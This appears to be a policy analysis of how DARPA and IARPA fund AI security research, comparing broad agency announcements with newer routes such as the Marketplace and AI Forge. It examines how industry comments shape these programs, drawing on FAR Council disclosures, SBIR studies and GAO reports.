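Some evidence suggests that a lighter process brings in new firms. In December 2024 DARPA held a pitch day on AI and biotechnology for 77 presenters chosen from their white papers. It made 42 awards, 29 of them to performers who had never worked with DARPA. But DARPA might have attracted many newcomers by any route, since biotechnology companies have less history with the Pentagon than defence contractors do. The pitch day also shows that DARPA can make quick awards at a reasonable scale. Its Disruption Opportunities scheme can take an unclassified idea to a new investment in under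 120 days.

### The objection

Faster funding routes may support less basic research. An agency browsing a catalogue will look for something it can use soon. TrojAI spent more than four years finding out which detection methods worked, and much of what it learned was that promising methods failed on new kinds of model. An agency probably wouldn't buy research like that after watching a video. A private buyer of one detector also has little reason to pay for thousands of test models that everyone else can use.

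The Marketplace accepts research at any stage. Companies must rate their technology's maturity on a standard scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in use), but the rating doesn't affect whether an entry is awardable. An early idea can still fail to find a buyer, because the agencies that browse the catalogue have their own budgets and urgent problems.

AI Forge is a better reply, since DARPA describes its projects as fundamental research and expects university teams to do the work. Its weakness is the twelve-month limit. A doctorate takes several years, and a team that discovers in month ten that its method fails on larger models has little time to find out why. Teams can enter later cycles, but the challenges may have changed by then, as they did between the first and second. The short cycle suits a fast-moving field better than one that requires repeating the same measurements for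 years.

The other part of the objection is that the newer routes make less information public. In a BAA, the government publishes what it wants and often how it will measure success. Federal users can see the Marketplace's videos, but the public can't, and IARPA doesn't disclose who assessed them. In AI Forge, the winners become Riverside's subcontractors, so their awards may be harder to trace than DARPA's own. DARPA's announcement of the program doesn't name the eight companies that helped choose the challenges.

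Programs run through a BAA, such as IARPA's TrojAI and BENGAL, also withhold information. IARPA kept the comments on TrojAI's draft private and has published no budget for BENGAL. AI Forge, by contrast, publishes its challenges, answers applicants' questions in public and expects its teams to release their code. The Marketplace leaves the larger gap in the public record, because without a list of entries and awards nobody outside the government can tell whether it has funded any AI security work.

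A catalogue seems right for a product such as a working scanner for poisoned data, which an agency could test on its own files within weeks. Nobody knows which method will find trojans in AI agents, so that research needs several teams, common tests and enough time for most of the ideas to fail. An agency could organise this through other transactions, and the Accelerator comes fairly close, so the length and design of a program matter more here than the type of agreement.

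### Are BAAs disappearing?

DARPA still uses broad agency announcements (BAAs). Besides the DICE announcement in June, it posted the *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026) on August 28 and will accept proposals under it for a year. Other DARPA offices have moved to different formats. The *Strategic Technology Office-wide Innovation Solutions Opening Announcement* (2025) runs until October 2027. It requires an abstract first and accepts full proposals only if the government requests them. For applicants, this is very similar to the Information Innovation Office's BAA.

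IARPA seems to have moved further away from BAAs. In June 2026 its *R&D Opportunities* listed only the Accelerator, and its Marketplace page later listed the Marketplace as the latest research solicitation. The last BAA IARPA issued for an AI security program appears to be BENGAL's, from November 2023. But IARPA still had an "Open BAAs" heading on its website in May, and it hasn't announced that it will stop using them. It may have had no program ready that needed one.

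The change fits a wider reorganisation of IARPA's parent, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). IARPA now belongs to ODNI's Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology, which has spent the past year trying to give intelligence agencies easier access to private technology. IARPA presented the Accelerator as part of "ODNI 2.0", a plan that Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025. The plan also involved cutting ODNI by more than 40%.

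IARPA's budget is secret, and there are no public figures for how many program managers it has now or had before the plan. If it has lost staff, that would be a practical reason to prefer a catalogue that an outside institute manages, since a program like TrojAI needs a manager and a test team for years.

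## How much industry responses change the programs

AI companies helped DARPA choose AI Forge's first research challenges, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's comments on a draft BAA made any difference.

### What would count as evidence

A good case that a comment changed a program needs the comment itself, a later change that matches it, and an official statement that the agency made the change because of the comment. For example, a company might publish a letter asking IARPA to cut a limit on false alarms from 5% to 0.5%. If the final announcement set the limit at 0.5%, and IARPA explained that a commenter had shown how many clean models the old limit would flag, it would be hard to doubt that the letter influenced the change.

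If the agency doesn't explain why it changed a draft, a match between a company's letter and the final text could be a coincidence, since several people often spot the same flaw and some of them work for the agency. If the letter asked for 600 clean test models and the final text has exactly 600, coincidence is unlikely, but a request for "more realistic tests" would match almost any revision. The agency's explanation is also weak evidence without the letter, because officials have some reason to exaggerate how much they listened.

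Comparing texts misses some influence. A commenter might persuade an agency to abandon the program, or to keep a target that everyone else wanted to drop, and neither would appear as an edit.

When an agency keeps comments on a draft private, outsiders can at most compare the draft with the final version. They can't see the agency's reasons for its changes or who suggested them, so nobody can trace TrojAI's edits to a company. SABER's published questions show what industry asked, but DARPA didn't explain why it loosened its rule on subcontractors.

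### What the rule-writers publish

The officials who write the government's purchasing rules disclose far more about comments than IARPA or DARPA do. The FAR Council's *You Said, We Did* (2026) is a web page about feedback on the rewritten FAR. The Council received almost 1,600 comments, 80% of them from industry, 7% from industry associations and 13% from federal employees. It gives about 40 examples of what commenters wanted, what it changed and why the change matters. Three of them concern research contracts:

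- Commenters objected to wording that steered contracting officers towards "only a reasonable number of responsible sources", because it could shut out capable start-ups. The proposed rule drops it.
- Many contracting officers ran BAAs under the procedures for ordinary negotiated purchases, which commenters called impractical when a BAA draws a lot of responses. The proposed rule makes clear that officers don't have to.
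- The rewrite had removed text on the kinds of agreement that can follow from a BAA. The Council put it back.

Some changes elsewhere were larger. The Council had planned for any rule not required by law to expire after four years unless renewed. It dropped this plan after commenters warned that small businesses couldn't keep up with constant changes.

These examples are good evidence that comments affected the rules, but the Council itself described both the complaint and the edit in each one. It chose which examples to show, mentions few refusals, and doesn't name the commenters or count how many wanted each change. All the changes are still proposals. But the Council does connect particular complaints to particular edits, which IARPA doesn't seem to have done for any of its AI security drafts.

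The 2022 rule on talking to industry has a more complete record because the drafters responded to the suggestions they rejected as well as those they accepted. The accepted changes were small. According to the Federal Register notice, the drafters replaced "the commercial sector" with "industry" to make clear that the rule was not limited to commercial suppliers, and removed wording that seemed to limit it to market research. They rejected requests to expand the rule beyond the FAR's opening part.

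| Case | Comments public? | Matching change? | Official explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI's draft | No | Possibly | No |
| SABER's questions | Yes | One clear case | No |
| AI Forge's second set of challenges | No | Unknown | No |
| 2022 rule on talking to industry | In summary | Yes, mostly wording | Yes |
| FAR overhaul | In paraphrase | Yes, some of it substantial | Yes |

### Details are easier to change than the threat

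Industry responses can lead an agency to change a program's goals to make them achievable, its measures of success, its contract requirements, or the threat it addresses. The first three are much easier to change than the threat. If a company shows that no scanner can check 1,000 large models a day on one graphics processor, the program manager can lower the number without changing the rest of the plan. Switching from trojans to the theft of model weights would require different tests, different experts and probably a new budget.

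DARPA's leaders approve the concept before a BAA comes out, as a former manager recounts in *The DARPA Model*. IARPA may ask for information earlier, but its *Requests for Information* page, archived in 2020, requires every request to be "rooted in an idea" and rules out using one to generate ideas for a program. Its current site has the same rule. IARPA accepts that companies may reply to influence the direction of a future BAA, so a company could reasonably hope to change how a program approaches a threat, but not which threat it addresses.

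Industry probably influences the choice of threat mostly through conversation. Windham, in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, describes decisions at DARPA as mostly "bottom-up", with leaders identifying broad areas and program managers developing proposals in consultation with researchers. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, a case study of DARPA, describes managers bringing competing companies together at invitation-only workshops. Such meetings leave little public record, so the lack of evidence in published documents doesn't mean that industry has little influence. Companies may have affected some programs most before anyone wrote a draft.

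A threat also has to suit the way these agencies work. *How Advanced Research Project Agencies Pick Their Programs* (Frank and Brown, 2024) draws on discussions with experts to describe "Goldilocks" problems, which are at the edge of current knowledge but can still be attempted with a clear success or failure within a set time. Trojans fit this description well because a test team knows which models it has tampered with. A threat that nobody knows how to measure fits badly, even if it is serious. A company that wants an agency to take up a neglected threat might therefore get further by suggesting a good test than by arguing that the threat is frightening.

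An agency would be wrong to treat comments as votes on which threat to study. Giving one person discretion is partly a way to support ideas that a majority would reject, and an agency that followed the most popular comments would lose some of that benefit. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* compares choices by program directors at ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, with those that ordinary peer review would have made. The directors tended to fund proposals on which experts disagreed more, and seemed to prefer those that reviewers called "creative". These were energy proposals, so the result is only limited direct evidence about choosing threats to AI.

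### What happens when firms choose the topic

The best evidence on industry's role in setting topics comes from the US Air Force's part of Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal program that funds research by small firms. In a conventional SBIR competition, officials specify what they want, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

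Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared the two. Three officials scored each application independently, and the available budget determined the score needed to win. Firms just above that score should be much like firms just below it, so a later difference between them probably comes from the award. The main sample had 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and hadn't won an SBIR award before. The researchers followed them until January 2023.

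| Later outcome | Sample average | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR | About 17% | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | About 7% | +12 points | No positive effect |
| Patent | About 11% | +8.9 points | No positive effect |
| Further SBIR awards | Not given here | No effect | More likely |

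The open awards did better even though they were smaller, at about $50,000 for the first phase compared with $150,000 for conventional awards. Open competitions attracted younger firms with less defence experience, which may explain part of the result. Some of the benefit also seems to come from firms' freedom to choose what to propose. Open awards helped firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions too, and conventional awards led to more patenting when officials described the topic less narrowly. Howell and colleagues think firms brought the Air Force technologies it hadn't known about or hadn't realised it could use.

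The study has some limits even for the Air Force. It counted later defence contracts even if they were for a different technology than the award. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell held an unpaid government position for the research. These ties help explain how they got scores that the Air Force never publishes, but they are also a reason for some caution.

The study is hard to apply to AI security, mainly because a BAA falls between the two kinds of competition. TrojAI's announcement was much less restrictive than a request for a particular coating, and an office-wide BAA is closer still to an open competition. The study also tested letting firms choose the topic themselves, which gives them much more influence than asking them to comment on an official's choice.

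Measuring success by patents, investment and contracts also favors technology that somebody wants to buy soon. A finding that a promising trojan detector fails on large language models would produce none of these, though an intelligence agency would want to know it. The results are a good reason to keep an open route alongside planned programs, especially for companies adapting a commercial product, but they give little reason to let companies choose the subject of a program like TrojAI.

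*Small Business Research Programs* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that open topics accounted for about half of all award money across the government in the SBIR program and a related one in fiscal year 2023, or $2.2 billion. At the Pentagon, 16% of proposals on open topics won an award, compared with 24% on conventional ones. GAO treats the lower rate as a sign of stronger competition, though officials pointed out that some open proposals don't fit an agency's priorities. Open topics also drew more first-time applicants.

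GAO reports a drawback of open topics that is particularly relevant to AI security. A Department of Homeland Security official explained that a conventional topic can bring in several solutions to the same problem, so the agency can pick the best, while an open topic will probably bring only one. Researchers in TrojAI learned a lot by running different detectors on the same hidden models. That comparison would have been impossible if every team had chosen its own threat.

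GAO couldn't tell whether open or conventional topics lead to more products, because the data were too unreliable. Agencies also use the labels inconsistently. At three agencies, more than a third of the "conventional" solicitations were as broad as other agencies' "open" ones. Howell and colleagues avoid much of this problem by studying only one service, where the two kinds of solicitation were very different.

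GAO does not seem to have reviewed IARPA, or how well agencies consult industry before issuing a research solicitation. It reviewed DARPA in 2015, but studied whether the agency's technologies reached users. Nobody appears to have audited what these agencies do with the comments they receive.

### Large contractors and everyone else

A large defence contractor can send people to every Proposers' Day and assign an engineer to review each draft. Over time, it could shift tests and contract terms towards what it already sells. Conflict-of-interest rules cover a company that writes the requirements for its own product, but they don't stop several contractors from separately asking for the same easy target.

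The Air Force study gives some support to this worry. Conventional awards mainly made firms more likely to win further SBIR awards, and policymakers have long complained about "SBIR mills", firms that rely on repeated awards and have little interest in selling a product. This pattern is consistent with firms specialising in whatever officials ask for, but it doesn't show that the firms wrote the topics.

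A contractor trying to shape a BAA in its favor is likely to gain more by influencing the test than the description of the work. For instance, a company whose scanner needs many example models could ask the agency to supply thousands of them, and the request would sound reasonable. Having a separate team run the tests on hidden models makes it harder to gain an advantage this way, but doesn't rule it out. Comments from rivals also help, since companies with different methods have good reason to object.

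Small firms and universities may not respond, even if they have objections. Losing an engineer for two weeks hardly matters to a large contractor but is serious for a ten-person start-up. The FAR Council's figures don't show how much of the 80% from industry came from small firms, though small-business concerns prompted several of the changes it lists.

There is decent evidence that newcomers will respond when the task is manageable and the reward is clear. Open SBIR topics drew first-time applicants, and DARPA received nearly 130 replies when it asked universities for eight pages about AI Forge. But the SBIR applicants were competing for awards, and the universities were positioning themselves to compete. Commenting on a draft BAA offers less reward, so the agency would have to make it easier, perhaps by asking three specific questions and accepting one-page answers.

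Poor feedback may also keep newcomers from learning how to contribute. Several of the small businesses GAO interviewed found agencies' comments on their rejected proposals too general to use. One part of an agency sent one or two generic sentences on each criterion and offered no further feedback on open topics. Firms that don't learn why their ideas failed are probably less able to tell the agency what to change.

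### What AI developers know and agencies don't

Consultation matters more in AI than in many other fields because companies build most of the leading systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) cites Stanford researchers who found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% the year before. Developers can see how users attack their products and what goes wrong in training. An agency that plans research without this knowledge could spend three years studying an attack that companies had already stopped.

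Agencies also struggle to judge what companies tell them. GAO interviewed officials at the departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and at the General Services Administration, and all five were short of technical experts. Some officials called such experts critical for defining requirements. One team at Veterans Affairs had trouble setting criteria for choosing vendors because it lacked technical experts.

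The five agencies were mostly buying AI for their own use. DARPA and IARPA recruit technical specialists as program managers, so the shortage is probably less severe there. Still, even a very good researcher outside a company can't inspect its incident records or training runs.

GAO also describes a case in which the General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance and the vendor added a chatbot that nobody had asked for. Vendor-driven buying can bring new features quickly, but GAO warns that agencies may end up without suitable contract terms for the AI. In research, the corresponding risk is that a developer steers an agency towards threats that worry its customers and away from tests that might make its own models look bad.

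An agency can reduce this risk by asking developers for facts and deciding for itself which threat to address. It could ask how often attackers try to extract training data, which attacks current defences miss, and how much access an outside tester could have. A company is well placed to answer these questions, but much less well placed to judge how much damage a leaked document would do to an intelligence operation. The agency should also ask rival developers and independent testers the same questions, because it may not have the staff to check a single company's answer.

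The most serious worry about industry's role seems to be that agencies depend on knowledge only a few companies have. An agency can get more comments from small firms by shortening its forms, but it can't easily get this knowledge elsewhere.

### Consulting after the aims are fixed

Many proposers suspect that consultation comes too late to change a program, and they are largely right about the choice of threat. According to IARPA's *Engage with us*, IARPA usually holds a Proposers' Day shortly before it releases a BAA. One respondent to the 2022 rule complained that talking to industry was becoming a "check the box" exercise. The drafters disagreed but gave no figures on how often such talks had changed anything.

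An agency can reasonably wait until it has a plan before asking industry for comments. People give better answers about a specific plan than about AI threats in general, and a manager who has to defend a program should be free to choose its subject. Commenters can also catch a bad test at this stage, before it spoils years of work. But if the agency has already chosen the threat, it should say so and ask about the parts it might still change.

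Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) publishes its thinking at an earlier stage. *Scaling Trust*, first published in 2025, sets out the reasoning for a planned program to help AI agents coordinate securely. ARIA called it an early formulation, asked for feedback and said it wasn't yet a funding opportunity. ARIA later published a second version, and the program now has nearly £50 million.

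Anyone can compare the two versions, which makes ARIA's process easier to follow than TrojAI's, but a change between them wouldn't prove that a comment caused it. ARIA had also chosen its general subject before it asked for feedback on the thesis, so even this approach gives outsiders more say over how to tackle a problem than over which problem to choose.

### Cheap ways to make influence visible

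The simplest remedy is for the agency to publish a short summary of comments and changes with the final announcement. The agency could use the FAR Council's format and add how many people raised each point and which main suggestions it rejected. For a program with twenty or thirty comments, this might take an official a few days. An entry could be as brief as "Four commenters thought the speed target too high. We lowered it for the first stage."

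The summary makes companies' comments less confidential, especially when so few companies respond that rivals can guess who made which comment. Vaguer entries reduce this risk, but they are weaker evidence because outsiders cannot check whether the change closely matches the suggestion. A reasonable compromise would be to ask each company for a short public version of its comment and keep the technical details private.

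A comment may describe a working attack on a system that the government already uses, and no summary should include that. Companies may also be less frank about their own failures if they expect any of their comments to become public, so the agency should explain before the deadline what it plans to publish.

A public summary of replies to IARPA's RFIs may reveal little confidential information. The agency's archived page warned that replies were "freely shared" and should contain nothing proprietary, although it didn't specify who would see them. But the rewritten FAR includes a duty to protect replies, so IARPA would now be wise to get respondents' permission before publishing a summary.

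Publishing a marked-up comparison of the draft and final BAA would take even less work. Both texts are already public, so it would reveal nothing about individual companies. It wouldn't explain the changes, but outsiders would no longer have to reconstruct a draft from press reports, as they largely do for TrojAI.

Other transactions and similar agreements outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) need more attention. GAO has warned that other transactions may be less accountable and transparent than ordinary contracts. If an agency negotiates goals privately with one company, there may be no draft to compare with the final version. The agency could still publish a paragraph on whom it consulted and what it changed as a result.

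Agencies could also wait until a program ends to publish the comments. Frank and Brown recommend that agencies review finished programs in a consistent way, covering what worked, what didn't and what future managers should know. These reviews could include the early comments and whether they proved right. After six or seven years, the method a company wanted to hide has often appeared in a paper or a product, so publication would do much less harm. For TrojAI, it would be useful to know whether anyone warned IARPA in January 2019 that detectors would learn the quirks of their example models.
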